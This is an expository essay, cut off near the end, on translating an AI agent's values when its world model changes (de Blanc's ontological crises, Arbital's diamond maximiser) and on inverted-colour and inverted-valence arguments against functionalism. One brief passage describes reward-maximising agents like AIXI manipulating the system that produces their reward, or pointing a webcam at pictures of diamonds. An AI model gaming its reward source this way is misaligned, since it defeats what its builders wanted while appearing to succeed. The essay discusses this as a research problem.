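# Inverted colours, inverted pleasure and pain, and the limits of translating values by structure

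## What does it mean to translate values by structure, and what could that miss?

Translating values means restating an agent's goals so that they still apply after the agent changes its model of the world. The problem comes from the theory of artificial agents, but people also face it whenever they discover that something they cared about doesn't exist or isn't what they thought. One proposed solution uses only structure. It gives each state in the new model the value of the old state that has the same causes, effects and observable signs.

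That proposal raises the question of whether such relations determine what an experience is like, which philosophers have debated since the seventeenth century. Two people might sort, name and compare colours in the same way even though red looks to one as green looks to the other. Perhaps two creatures could likewise pursue and avoid the same things even though the states that feel good to one feel bad to the other. If so, a translation could match every old state to its structural counterpart and still lose what the agent valued.

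### Goals written on a model

A world model is an agent's representation of the possible states of the world and how they follow one another. A utility function assigns each state a number, higher for the states the agent prefers. When an action's outcome is uncertain, the agent multiplies the number for each possible state by that state's probability and adds up the results. It picks the action with the highest total. A robot whose goal is to stand at the right end of a corridor might assign 1 to that position and 0 to every other. An action with a 70 per cent chance of getting it there is worth 0.7.

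The numbers are assigned to states of the agent's model and relate to the world only through that model, so an agent that replaces its model no longer knows what to assign them to. Peter de Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, using "ontology" to mean a world model. His example is an agent schooled in classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its new model may contain no atoms, and the old goal has nothing to refer to. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives the human example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild aims that made sense only within the old view.

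Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes an imaginary agent whose only goal is to make diamond. Its programmers know atomic physics but not nuclear physics. They define diamond as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms, and they let the agent consider only models built from indivisible atoms. The agent then runs experiments that reveal nuclei and quantum effects, but it can't make the common-sense inference that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons. The simplest atomic model that fits its data is an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. The agent therefore tries to make diamond in the supposed world outside that computer. Arbital calls the step this agent can't take "utility rebinding" and lists it as an open problem. Even the common-sense answer requires a value judgment, because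 someone has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two extra neutrons, counts as carbon.

Defining goals over the agent's own inputs avoids the problem, because the set of possible inputs stays the same whatever the agent comes to believe about their source. For example, AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, tries to maximise the values in a reward channel. De Blanc finds this approach unsatisfactory because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes the builders want to see in the world, and the agent may try to manipulate whatever system produces it. Arbital makes the same point with the example of an agent that wants to see diamonds and can point its webcam at pictures of them. Goals about the world behind the inputs still need to be translated.

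### De Blanc's method

De Blanc works with models that have a finite number of hidden states, which the agent cannot observe directly. At each time step the agent sends the model a motor symbol, such as "move left". The model then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the symbol and the previous state, and outputs a sensor symbol, such as "left end", with probabilities that depend on the new state. A set of matrices describes the model completely. Each action k has a transition matrix T(k), in which each column gives the probabilities of the next state from one current state. An output matrix A gives, in each column, the probabilities of the sensor symbols for one state. The old model O₀ and the new model O₁ must use the same motor and sensor symbols, which de Blanc treats as fixed features of the agent's body.

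The translation is a map φ from the new states to the old ones. It gives each new state a probability distribution over the old states, and the value of the new state is the average of the old values under that distribution. A new state that counts as 70 per cent old state r and 30 per cent old state t is worth 0.7 U(r) + 0.3 U(t). De Blanc calls this composing the utility function with φ. The method depends on finding a good φ.

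De Blanc sets three requirements for the map φ. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled. If the models are isomorphic, φ should be an isomorphism, and if they are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be one. An isomorphism is a one-to-one matching of two structures that preserves every relation in them. For finite-state models, this means that under each action, the probability of moving from one state to another equals the probability of moving between their matching states, and that matching states produce each sensor symbol with the same probability. De Blanc expects the models to be nearly isomorphic in most cases, because both describe the same reality and so should resemble each other.

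To measure how far a map falls short, he adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, though it may not be a true inverse of φ. A state of the new model can then be translated into the old model with φ, updated using the old model's prediction for action k, and translated back with φ⁻¹. If the maps are good, the result should be close to what the new model predicts directly, so φ⁻¹T₀(k)φ should approximate T₁(k). The same should hold with the two models exchanged. Computer scientists call this ability of two systems to simulate each other bisimulation. The maps should also preserve predictions about sensory input, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ should be close to A₀.

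"Close" has an exact meaning here. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is

D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ).

It is zero when the two agree and grows as they part, and it is infinite if q gives no chance at all to something that p allows. For matrices de Blanc adds up the divergences of the columns. The total to minimise, over both maps together, is

Σₖ [ D(T₁(k) ‖ φ⁻¹T₀(k)φ) + D(T₀(k) ‖ φT₁(k)φ⁻¹) ] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

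(The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each of the two sensor terms, so the matrix sizes don't match; the version above follows de Blanc's verbal description.) A hill-climbing program minimises the total. It starts from random entries for φ and φ⁻¹, makes small changes, keeps the ones that lower the total and stops when no small change helps. The search can get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

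De Blanc tried the method on the corridor. The agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares, where it can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to be at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. The program found several local optima, and the table below shows the matching from the best of ten runs. The last column shows what the same map would do for an agent whose goal is the square next to the right end.

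| New square | Old square, with probability | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the square beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The result for the right end agrees with intuition, as de Blanc remarks. He also observes that a round trip from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the starting state. That is fair for the ends but overstates the recovery for the middle of the longer corridor, because four squares cannot hold all the information in five. Square 3 returns to itself with probability 0.276 and is more likely to land on each of its neighbours.

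A corridor looks much the same from either end, but the motor and sensor symbols shared by the two models rule out a matching that reverses it and sends the agent to the wrong side. "Move left" in one model has to match "move left" in the other, and the sight of the left end has to match too. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, but within its small domain it works as he intended, provided that something in the inputs, outputs or transitions distinguishes the states.

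### When two matchings fit equally well

Sometimes structure doesn't determine how to translate an agent's values into a new model. For example, an agent's old model might have three states, a, b and c. State c leads to a or b with probability 1/2 each, and both lead back to c. The agent has only one action, and all three states produce the same sensor reading. Its utility function gives U(a) = 1 and U(b) = U(c) = 0. The agent then adopts a new model with states x, y and z, in which z leads to x or y with probability 1/2 each and both lead back to z.

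State z has to correspond to c, since only these two have more than one possible successor. The other pairs can go either way.

| Matching | Value of x | Value of y | Value of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x with a, y with b | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x with b, y with a | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both matchings are isomorphisms, but they differ on the only thing the agent cares about. The problem comes from the old model alone, where swapping a and b leaves every transition probability unchanged. An isomorphism from a structure to itself is called an automorphism. Every structure has one that moves nothing, and any other automorphism is a symmetry.

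All such disagreements between exact matchings come from symmetries. Suppose that f and g are two isomorphisms from the new model to the old. Undoing f and then applying g maps the old model onto itself, which makes the combination an automorphism. The two translations assign the same values exactly when this automorphism maps every state to one of equal utility. If the agent had valued a and b equally, the choice of matching would not have mattered. The harm comes from a utility function that assigns different values to states that have the same place in the structure.

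De Blanc's measure gives both matchings a perfect score of zero, so it cannot be used to choose between them. Blends of the two score equally well. Let φ send x to a with probability p and to b otherwise, and let it send y to b with probability p and to a otherwise. With a suitable φ⁻¹, the total is zero for every p from 0 to 1, and the translated values are p for x and 1 − p for y. A hill-climbing program stops at whichever of these solutions it reaches, so what the agent will want depends on the program's random starting numbers.

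The even blend, with p = 1/2, favours neither candidate, but it makes x and y worth 1/2 each, so an agent that once cared only about the difference between a and b becomes indifferent between their successors. It also shows that two of de Blanc's requirements conflict. If structure alone determines φ, then φ must treat x and y alike, because structure does not distinguish them, and only an even blend does that. But an even blend is not one-to-one, so it is not the isomorphism that de Blanc requires when two models are isomorphic, as these are.

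The difficulty goes away if we change the example slightly, so that b stays put with probability 1/2 and returns to c with probability 1/2, and y does the same in the new model, with z in place of c. Now b is the only old state that can follow itself, and y is the only new one, so they must be matched, which leaves a for x. The reversed matching pairs y with a, which implies that y always moves to z. It therefore gives zero probability to y staying put, which happens half the time, so its divergence is now infinite instead of zero. Only one matching is left, and it gives x a value of 1.

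### What a state does and what it is like

The lopsided version of the example determines which new state takes over the role of a, but not why a was worth 1. If the agent valued a for its role, such as always leading straight back to c, then the translation has kept everything that mattered. But people often value a state for how it feels, and explaining what might then go wrong requires four notions from the philosophy of mind.

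Phenomenal quality is what an experience is like for the one who has it. Alex Byrne's *Inverted Qualia*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, introduces the idea with a person who sees patches of vermilion, crimson and turquoise one after another. The three experiences differ in what they are like, and the crimson one is more like the vermilion one than like the turquoise one. Such qualities are usually called "qualia", and few philosophers would deny that they exist in this plain sense. According to Block's *Qualia*, the dispute is over whether they can be characterised in functional or purely cognitive terms. Byrne's example shows why this is hard to settle by inspection. A description of structure can include the resemblance between crimson and vermilion, because resemblance is a relation. John Locke's case, in which a violet looks to one man as a marigold looks to another, raises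 the question of whether anything about crimson is left over once all such relations are included.

Valence is the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience. Pleasant experiences have positive valence and unpleasant ones negative valence (Walicki 2026, *Pleasantness of a Different Kind*). In *On Valence*, Carruthers counts bodily pain, tiredness, discomfort and bodily pleasures among the states that have it, and reports a growing view that valence is the common currency of intuitive decisions in people and other animals. He compares two accounts of valence. On one, it is a kind of command directed at the experience, "more of this!" or "less of this!" On the other, which he prefers, it represents how good or bad something is for the creature in adaptive terms. Valence differs from utility in the sense used above. A utility function is a list of numbers that guides choice, and it may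 give a high number to a state that hurts, or to a state of the world in which nobody feels anything.

Two systems are functional duplicates if their states have the same causal relations to inputs, to outputs and to each other. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) gives the most exact version of this idea. It specifies a functional organisation by listing the components, the possible states of each, and the rules for how each component's state depends on earlier states and inputs and how outputs depend on those states. The specification does not include what the components are made of, so silicon chips could in principle realise the organisation of a brain. It must be detailed enough to determine how the system is disposed to behave. Chalmers also requires that duplicates be in corresponding states when they are compared, since a sleeping twin does not share the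 experiences of a waking one. Functional duplicates must share more than behaviour, because two systems can respond alike and work differently inside, but they need not be physical duplicates.

Functionalism is the view that mental states, including feelings, are determined by their causal roles. Janet Levin's *Functionalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004) gives a deliberately simple theory of pain as an example. Pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be out of that state, anxiety and, in the absence of stronger desires, wincing or moaning. On this theory, whatever plays that role in a creature is its pain, whether it is made of neurons or anything else. Functionalism therefore implies that two creatures that are functionally alike must also be mentally alike, as the Stanford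 Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on inversion explains. Critics answer that a purely relational description cannot distinguish two experiences with the same causal structure.

Putnam's functionalism and de Blanc's structural translation use the same kind of mathematical model. *The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975) proposed that pain is a functional state of a probabilistic automaton, a system in which each state, together with the sensory inputs, determines the probabilities of the next state and of the motor outputs. De Blanc's finite-state model has the same form, but it describes the world instead of the organism, so its inputs and outputs are reversed. Putnam also asked that the inputs that signal pain have a high disvalue on the machine's "preference function", so that the theory would cover the badness of pain as well as its causes.

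The philosopher David Lewis later gave functional definitions a form that removes the names of mental states. For example, one can write that there are four states, and that bodily injury tends to cause one of them, which in turn tends to produce the other three along with wincing or moaning. Each state is identified only by its place in these relations, just as labels are irrelevant under de Blanc's rule. Levin notes that functionalists must also require that only one assignment of states in each individual satisfy the definitions. The symmetric example above violates that requirement.

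Chalmers allows that functional duplicates with different experiences may be logically possible, and says that this would be enough to refute the functionalist claim that phenomenal properties are identical to functional ones. But he argues that the laws of nature in the actual world give functional duplicates the same experiences. If he is right, structure is a reliable sign of feeling even if the two are not identical, so his law would be nearly as useful as functionalism to somebody building an agent for this world.

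### Non-uniqueness and omission

Structural translation can therefore fail in two ways, which need different remedies. One is non-uniqueness, where several structural translations fit equally well but assign different values. This requires a symmetry, as in the example where a and b could change places. The standard arguments about inverted colours also use a symmetry, which PhilPapers' *The Inverted Spectrum* describes as an axis along which colour sensations could swap while all the relations between them stayed the same. The remedy is to look for more structure. A single relation that holds for one candidate but not the other can be enough, as it was when b began to stay put half the time.

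A translation fails by omission when it is the single best fit but ignores a quality that the values were about. This can happen without any symmetry. Suppose that in the lopsided model, a was worth 1 because a certain creature feels pleasure in that state. Suppose also that two worlds fit the new model exactly, with the same transitions and sensor readings, but the creature feels pleasure in x in one world and pain in x in the other. The method receives the same matrices in both cases, so it returns the same answer, U(x) = 1. If both worlds are possible, that answer is wrong in one of them, however good the fit. Adding more relations does not help if the two worlds share those too.

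Adding marks to the structure to show which states are pleasant would not solve the problem. The programmer could easily mark those states in the old model, but the right states in the new model would already need the same marks, and the translation was supposed to work out which states those are.

A functionalist has a better reply, that the two worlds can't both be possible if they share the creature's whole functional organisation, because that organisation determines what the creature feels. But this reply works only for models that include that much detail. A world model might represent a dog's pain as a single state that follows an injury and precedes a yelp. Two such models can match perfectly even though neither contains the organisation that a functionalist would identify with the pain.

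## Why think that functional duplicates could see different colours?

The best-known challenge to functionalism is about colour and is much older than functionalism. In his *Essay* of 1689, John Locke supposed that a violet might produce in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's, and vice versa, because their sense organs were built differently. Both men would still call violets blue and marigolds yellow, and they would tell the two flowers apart equally well. Locke thought no one could ever discover the difference, because one man's mind cannot pass into another man's body to see what appears there.

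Locke wanted to show that neither man would be mistaken about the flowers. He believed that people's ideas are nearly alike and said there were many reasons to think so, but he gave none because he considered the question of little use for knowledge or the conveniences of life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Nicolas Malebranche, by contrast, had already doubted in the 1670s that many people have exactly the same sensations of red, yellow and blue.

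Philosophers now usually describe the exchange with a circle of hues, in which red lies opposite green and blue lies opposite yellow. To a perceiver called Invert, each thing looks the way a thing of the opposite hue looks to Nonvert, who has ordinary vision. The usual name, spectrum inversion, is a little misleading, because neither the light nor the objects change. Lemons stay yellow, and Invert calls them yellow. Human colour space is asymmetrical enough to make some such swaps detectable, but philosophers have mostly argued about whether any perceiver, human or not, could be inverted without a functional difference.

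### Behavioural, functional and physical duplicates

How much an inversion would prove depends on what Invert and Nonvert have in common. Locke's two men share only their behaviour, including what they would do in situations that never arise. Their case is a problem for behaviourism, which holds that mental states are just behaviour and dispositions to behave. A functionalist can accept the case as long as the two men work differently inside.

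| What Invert and Nonvert share | What is false if their colours could still differ |
|---|---|
| Behaviour and dispositions to behave | Behaviourism |
| Functional organisation | Functionalism and behaviourism |
| Physical makeup | Physicalism, functionalism and behaviourism |

The lower rows refute more because, as philosophers usually understand these theories, any difference in behaviour between creatures requires a difference in functional organisation, and any difference in functional organisation requires a physical difference, but not vice versa.

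In *What Psychological States are Not*, Block and Fodor (1972) were the first to use inversion as an objection to functionalism. They began with functionalism's advantages over its rivals. What an organism does depends on its beliefs, desires, memories and sensory inputs together, so no single pattern of behaviour corresponds to each mental state. Probably no single kind of brain state does either. After an early injury, the right hemisphere can take over language in a right-handed person, and distant species may feel pain with very different physiology. Putnam's version of functionalism avoids both problems by identifying mental states with states of an abstract machine.

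The theory they attacked also says that each organism has a unique best description as such a machine. Without that condition, fitting a machine to an organism would be too easy, because anything counts as a machine that is always in the same state if nothing that happens to it counts as a change of state.

The inversion argument itself is short:

1. If functionalism is true, two creatures with the same functional organisation must have the same mental states.
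2. Invert and Nonvert could have the same functional organisation and yet have different experiences when they look at a ripe tomato.
3. Therefore functionalism is false.

The dispute is over the second premise. Block and Fodor defended it by saying that the story is conceptually coherent, and that the usual objections, which rest on the impossibility of checking it, are unpersuasive. They claimed only that the story posed a serious prima facie problem for functionalism. Nobody can settle the matter by inspecting a functionalist theory of seeing red, because no functionalist has written one out in detail.

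Coherence is weak support for possibility. Nobody could work out by reflection alone that gold has the atomic number 79, so a story about gold with a different number is coherent in the relevant sense, but most philosophers agree that nothing with a different number could be gold. And if coherence were enough, functionalism's opponents could appeal instead to a "zombie", a functional duplicate that has no experiences. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker is unusual in accepting that inversion is coherent while denying that zombies are. If inversion is to add anything to the case against functionalism, there must be a better reason to think it possible. Shoemaker looked for one in a change that people could recognise in themselves.

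### From one person's colours to another's

Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a man who announces one day that he sees everything red as blue and everything blue as red. A glowing coal looks cold to him, and a clear sky looks warm. Wittgenstein thought we should be inclined to believe him, since he has always used the words "red" and "blue" as the rest of us do. According to Stern, this appears to be the first discussion of an inversion within a single person. Wittgenstein's case has an advantage over Locke's story, because the man can compare how things look now with how they looked yesterday.

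Wittgenstein himself doesn't seem to have accepted that two people could differ in this way without any sign of it in their behaviour. Shoemaker (2010), in *Intrasubjective/intersubjective*, describes the change within one person as a natural route to exactly that conclusion. The route has four steps, each of which is supposed to be possible if the one before it is:

1. A person's colours change places overnight.
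2. The person learns to use colour words as everyone else does, but remembers that things used to look different.
3. The person then forgets how things used to look, and now behaves just like someone who has lost the same memories without ever being inverted.
4. Somebody is inverted in this way from birth, and nothing in their behaviour shows it.

Block tells the first three steps as a story about surgery, which Ross recounts in detail in *Spectrum Inversion*. The day after the operation, ripe strawberries seem to have turned green. A few years later the patient starts calling them red to fit in, which takes effort at first but eventually takes none. Decades after the operation, strawberries still look the way green things once did. Ten years after that, the patient develops amnesia and loses all memory of the surgery and of how things looked before it. Block asks readers to imagine this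 happening to them, on the assumption that people can tell what their own experience would be like.

Phenomenal externalists could object even to the overnight change, because they hold that the colours of objects help determine what an experience is like. On their view, surgery that exchanged the brain states for red and green might leave the patient with the same colour experiences as before, realised by different brain states. They would then need to explain in some other way why the patient complains.

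Daniel Dennett questions whether the patient's memory can be trusted. By the second step, the patient calls coal red spontaneously, because of how it looks, but seems to recall that it once looked quite different. An altered memory would explain this as well as an altered experience would, and the patient has no independent way to tell which has happened. Amnesia further weakens Shoemaker's argument, because it removes the only evidence that the colours are still exchanged. Nothing now seems wrong to the patient, and the long adaptation may have turned the colours back.

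Even if the colours stay exchanged, the third step produces only a behavioural duplicate. Suppose some of the patient's old associations survive, so that the brain state now prompted by coal still has faint links to grass and cucumbers. The patient then differs in functional organisation from somebody who was never inverted, and a functionalist can attribute the difference in experience to that. The patient becomes a functional duplicate only if all those links have moved, but then it is also most tempting to say that the experience has moved with them.

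In the last step, Shoemaker argues that if someone's colours can differ from other people's for part of a life, they should be able to differ for the whole of it. This seems easier to accept than the earlier steps. But on what he named the Frege-Schlick view, one person can compare their own experiences, while comparing experiences between people makes no sense. Moritz Schlick was a logical positivist, and logical positivists held that a claim nobody can verify is meaningless. Gottlob Frege's reason concerned what words can express, and he used an example from geometry.

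In three-dimensional projective geometry, every theorem remains true if the words "point" and "plane" are swapped, along with the relations between them. For instance, the line that joins two points becomes the line in which two planes meet. Frege imagined two beings who can picture only such projective relations, one of whom pictures as a plane what the other pictures as a point. They would agree on every theorem and never discover the difference. He concluded that "point" has an objective meaning for both of them, which does not include what either one pictures. The swap is exact because the geometry has a perfect symmetry, like the one that let a and b change places in the three-state model.

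Frege's example shows that language might never reveal such a difference, but it doesn't show that no difference exists. Frege had to describe two different inner pictures just to give the example. The Frege-Schlick view also fits poorly with ordinary talk. It makes sense to say that tomatoes look red to most people, so anyone who holds the view must deny that this remark is about the quality of those people's experiences.

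Shoemaker accepted that functional relations account for the similarities among colour experiences, such as red looking more like orange than like green, because those similarities affect what people believe and do. But he denied that these relations account for the individual colours, which he identified with properties of the nervous system. The philosopher Austen Clark has argued that a scientific explanation of the similarities would also explain the individual colours. His critics reply that the colours could be swapped without changing any of the similarities. If Shoemaker is right, a structural translation would preserve how alike two colours look but not how either looks.

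### Inverted Earth

Block thinks he can answer the doubts about memory, but he also devised a thought experiment that avoids them. On Inverted Earth, the sky is yellow, grass is red and fire hydrants are green. The inhabitants use "red" to mean green and "blue" to mean yellow. Kidnappers take a sleeping person there and fit the person's eyes with lenses that swap the colours back. The traveller wakes up and notices no difference, because the hydrants look as they did at home and everybody calls them "red".

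At first the traveller wrongly believes that the hydrants are red. Block argues that this changes with time, and compares it to moving to a place where Margaret Thatcher has a double. A newcomer who sees the double and says "That's Thatcher" is mistaken, but after enough years of seeing only the double, the newcomer's thoughts come to be about her. In the same way, someone who has lived on Inverted Earth for fifty years means green by "red", as the neighbours do. The traveller's experience of a hydrant is now caused by green things and guides thought and action about them, but it still feels the way seeing red felt on Earth.

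Unlike the surgery story, this case changes the world and keeps the person fixed, so nobody has to relearn or forget anything. The traveller's brain also stays the same in the relevant respects, so those who believe that experience depends only on what is inside the body have a reason to agree that the hydrants still look the same. On their view, the case also extends to two people, such as physical twins on the two planets. Block can also recover the original kind of inversion by comparing different objects. A strawberry on Earth and a lime on Inverted Earth are both red. After long residence, the traveller's experience of the lime correctly represents it as red but feels the way seeing green did at home.

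This is a problem only for what Block calls "long-arm" functionalism, which defines an experience partly by its relations to objects in the world. "Short-arm" functionalists count only relations that stop at the skin. The traveller's inner organisation and the quality of the experience both stay the same, as they would predict. De Blanc's method is short-arm, since it matches models by the agent's own sensor and motor symbols. An agent taken to Inverted Earth would go on receiving the symbols it was used to, so it would have no reason to revise its model and would accept green hydrants if it wanted red ones.

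Long-arm functionalists have replies too. The philosopher Fred Dretske ties what an experience represents to the function that evolution gave it, which fifty years abroad would not alter. Fiona Macpherson points out a problem with this view if the traveller's beliefs shift. The traveller would then say that strawberries look "red", meaning green, while the experience still represented them as red, and so would be persistently wrong about their own current experience. There is also some doubt that lenses could invert colours for human eyes. Block answers that there could be a similar race of people for whom the lenses would work, and that functionalists can hardly be content with a theory that is true of us but not of them. But this reply again relies on a merely conceivable case, and zombies would then serve his argument just as well.

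### A possible case in human genetics

People seem to differ slightly in how they experience colour. In 1968 Leo Hurvich and colleagues asked 50 people to find the green that was neither bluish nor yellowish, and their choices ranged from 490 to 520 nanometres. But tests can reveal these differences, so people who differ in this way aren't functional duplicates. Martine Nida-Rümelin argued in 1996 that genetics could produce a much larger difference that tests would not reveal.

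The human retina has three types of cone cell, which respond mainly to short, middle or long wavelengths because they contain different light-absorbing pigments. A later stage of processing compares the long-wave and middle-wave cones. If L and M are the amounts of light that their pigments absorb, the signal in this red-green channel is roughly

log L − log M = log(L/M).

A positive signal goes with red and a negative one with green. In some people with red-green blindness, the long-wave cones contain the middle-wave pigment. In others, the middle-wave cones contain the long-wave pigment. Either way, the two cone types respond identically, so the difference signal is always zero and the person cannot tell red from green.

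Somebody who inherited both abnormalities would have the two pigments switched. The channel would then carry log(M/L), the usual signal with its sign reversed. A tomato would produce the signal that grass produces in other people, but the person would still tell tomatoes from grass and would have learned to call tomatoes red. Vision scientists call this pseudonormal vision. Nobody has found a case, though the psychologist Stephen Palmer argues that a very small number of people should have it. The vision scientist Robert Boynton wrote in 1979 that such a person's sensations of red and green would be reversed, and that this would be difficult or impossible to prove. Nida-Rümelin concluded that functionalists cannot dismiss inversion without argument, because a philosophical theory should not rule out a hypothesis that colour scientists take seriously.

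In *Color Science and Spectrum Inversion*, Ross (1999) accepts that the pigments could switch but denies that the science shows that the colour experiences would switch too. That conclusion also requires what he calls phenomenal internalism, the assumption that a perceiver's physiological state alone determines the colour experience. An externalist can say that these people's brains encode red as a negative signal. Nida-Rümelin had anticipated this objection and replied that both brains would have the same signal, and only its cause, which the brain has no access to, would differ. Ross answers that this reply assumes internalism.

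Her reply also overlooks a difference inside the two brains. A negative signal leads most people to say "green" and think of grass, but it leads someone with switched pigments to say "red" and think of tomatoes. So even a functionalist who ignores the outside world can deny that the colours are reversed, because the negative signal plays a different role in each brain. A structural translation between the two people would also match signals by role, pairing a negative signal in one with a positive signal in the other. Colour science can describe the signals, but it doesn't establish whether experience depends on a signal's sign or its role.

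### What the laws of nature allow

So far, "possible" has had more than one meaning. A situation is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction, and naturally possible if it could happen under the actual laws of nature. Chalmers points out that we can understand the idea of a world without relativity, but that this doesn't refute Einstein. Similarly, he thinks we can understand the idea of inverted functional duplicates even though our laws of nature rule them out.

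Chalmers offers two thought experiments in which silicon chips gradually replace a brain's neurons, each doing exactly what the old cell did. The first, fading qualia, is about duplicates that have no experiences. Suppose that a person watching a basketball game has vivid experiences and that an all-silicon duplicate has none. As the neurons are replaced, experience either vanishes all at once when a single neuron is replaced, which would be unlike any law of nature we know, or it fades. If it fades, a system halfway along, which Chalmers calls Joe, sees pale pink where the original saw bright red. But Joe has the same functional organisation as the original, so he sincerely says that the uniforms are bright red. He is rational and conscious, but wrong about almost everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes the silicon duplicate must be conscious.

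The fading qualia argument does not rule out inversion. If the silicon duplicate saw blue instead of nothing, someone halfway through the replacement might see an intermediate colour, but would not be wrong about how bright it was or how many shades there were. Chalmers therefore needs a second thought experiment, dancing qualia.

Suppose that a person sees red when looking at an apple, that a silicon duplicate sees blue, and that between them is a series of versions of the person with 10 per cent of the brain replaced with silicon, then 20 per cent, and so on. Red and blue are too different for all ten steps from one to the other to be unnoticeable. So at least one neighbouring pair must have noticeably different experiences, even though their brains differ in no more than a tenth of their material. For simplicity, Chalmers supposes that one of the pair sees red and the other, whom he calls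 Bill, sees blue.

Surgeons next copy the silicon circuit that sets Bill apart and install the copy in the first person's head as a spare. A switch determines whether the original neurons or the spare circuit controls the rest of the brain. The person sees red when the neurons are in control, but must see blue when the spare is, because they are then physically just like Bill apart from some idle tissue. Flipping the switch back and forth therefore makes the apple look alternately red and blue. But both circuits do the same job, so the person thinks and acts exactly as they would have if the switch had not been flipped, and never remarks on the change. Chalmers finds it extremely implausible that someone rational and attentive could miss such a change, so he rejects the assumption that functional duplicates could see different colours.

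Chalmers does not regard this as a proof, and he lists several gaps. The switch does not rule out that a duplicate running much faster or slower sees different colours, or that a person's distant past affects their colours without leaving any physical trace. Nor does it rule out an inversion so slight that no single jump is noticeable, or changes at the edge of vision where nobody is paying attention. He considers these exceptions arbitrary and therefore unlikely. He also suggests, less convincingly, that performing the experiment would yield evidence that is hard to dispute. The set-up guarantees that the subject would report a steady red whether or not the colours danced, so the report would not be evidence for either hypothesis.

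The argument applies only to full functional duplicates, so it does not rule out the case of Wittgenstein's man, whose complaint shows that his functional organisation has changed. But if someone with the switched pigments of pseudonormal vision were a functional duplicate of a person with ordinary vision, Chalmers's principle would imply that tomatoes look the same to both of them.

### Does the reply to fading qualia work here too?

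Chalmers once considered dancing qualia the more powerful argument but now prefers fading qualia, according to Mogensen's *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025). Mogensen shows how someone who believes that consciousness requires a biological brain could answer the fading qualia argument. Suppose that the experience of the basketball game is one large pattern of brain activity. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is a pattern of brain activity, because "brain" has no sharp boundary. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers replace with gold, bit by bit. At some point it is indeterminate whether a bronze of Aristotle is still there, but there is never a bronze of anybody else. Likewise, it is indeterminate whether Joe has the original vivid experience, but certain that he has no other. Joe never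 sees pale pink, so he is never a conscious person who is wrong about what he sees.

Mogensen directs this reply only at the fading qualia argument, and as it stands it does not work against the dancing qualia argument. The reply requires that only the original person in the series has any experience, but in an inversion case the person at the other end has a different experience. The person with the switch is also conscious throughout. Mogensen grants that people might not notice brief gaps in consciousness, because nobody is there to notice them, but there is no gap when red turns to blue.

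A defender of inversion could adapt the reply by supposing that, for a long stretch of the series, it is indeterminate whether the person sees red or blue. If that stretch covered more than a tenth of the brain, no switch of Chalmers's size would take anyone from clearly seeing red to clearly seeing blue. Chalmers could make the switch bigger. He thinks it might control up to a quarter of the brain before we had to worry that flipping it created a new person. Or he could replace just the part of the visual cortex on which colour experience mainly depends. To answer both replies, the defender would have to hold that the indeterminate stretch is very long and that colour experience depends on what the whole brain is made of. Mogensen's assumption that experience belongs first to the whole pattern and only derivatively to its parts would support the second claim, but it gives no reason to expect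 that silicon would produce blue.

Two other points in Mogensen's paper transfer more easily. The first is that people learn about their experiences mostly by attending to what those experiences represent. Someone who tries to examine their experience of the sky ends up looking at the blue of the sky. Block and Shoemaker think that an inverted perceiver's experience of a tomato can represent it as red, just as everyone else's does. If the person's experience represents the tomato as red both before and after the switch, it is less surprising that they notice nothing.

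The other is a doubt about whether healthy people can always tell what they are experiencing. Victor Lamme's theory of vision holds that activity confined to the back of the brain can be enough for a visual experience, and that the person need not be able to report it. Block accepts a similar theory. If they are right, a healthy, attentive person's judgments about their experience can fail to match it, which contradicts the main premise of both of Chalmers's arguments. Chalmers replies that the molecules in a brain change constantly while its functional organisation stays much the same. Without the premise, such changes might alter colours without anyone noticing, and people would have no good reason to think that their own colours had stayed the same since a moment ago.

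## Which colour swaps would go unnoticed by human beings?

Many arguments about inversion assume that colours could change places without disturbing the relations between them. Shoemaker said in 1975 that he made this assumption for convenience. Whether it holds for human beings is largely an empirical question. People can say which of two colours looks lighter, which pairs look more alike and which colours look like mixtures, and a swap that changed any of these answers would be detectable. An undetectable swap must leave them all unchanged, which makes it a symmetry, or automorphism, of human colour space.

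The search is for colour swaps that would go unnoticed in people who had them from birth. Unlike Wittgenstein's man, these people have no change to report, so a swap could show up only in how they compare one colour with another.

### The colour solid

Colours vary in hue, saturation and lightness. Hue is what distinguishes red from green or blue. Saturation is the vividness of a hue, which is low in pastels and zero in black, white and grey. Lightness runs from black to white. Together they form a solid, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes with lightness as the vertical axis and white at the top. Hue is the direction around the axis and saturation is the distance from it. Researchers can construct such a solid by asking people to compare colours three at a time. For example, people with normal colour vision agree that red is more like orange than like green, so red should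 be closer to orange than to green in the solid.

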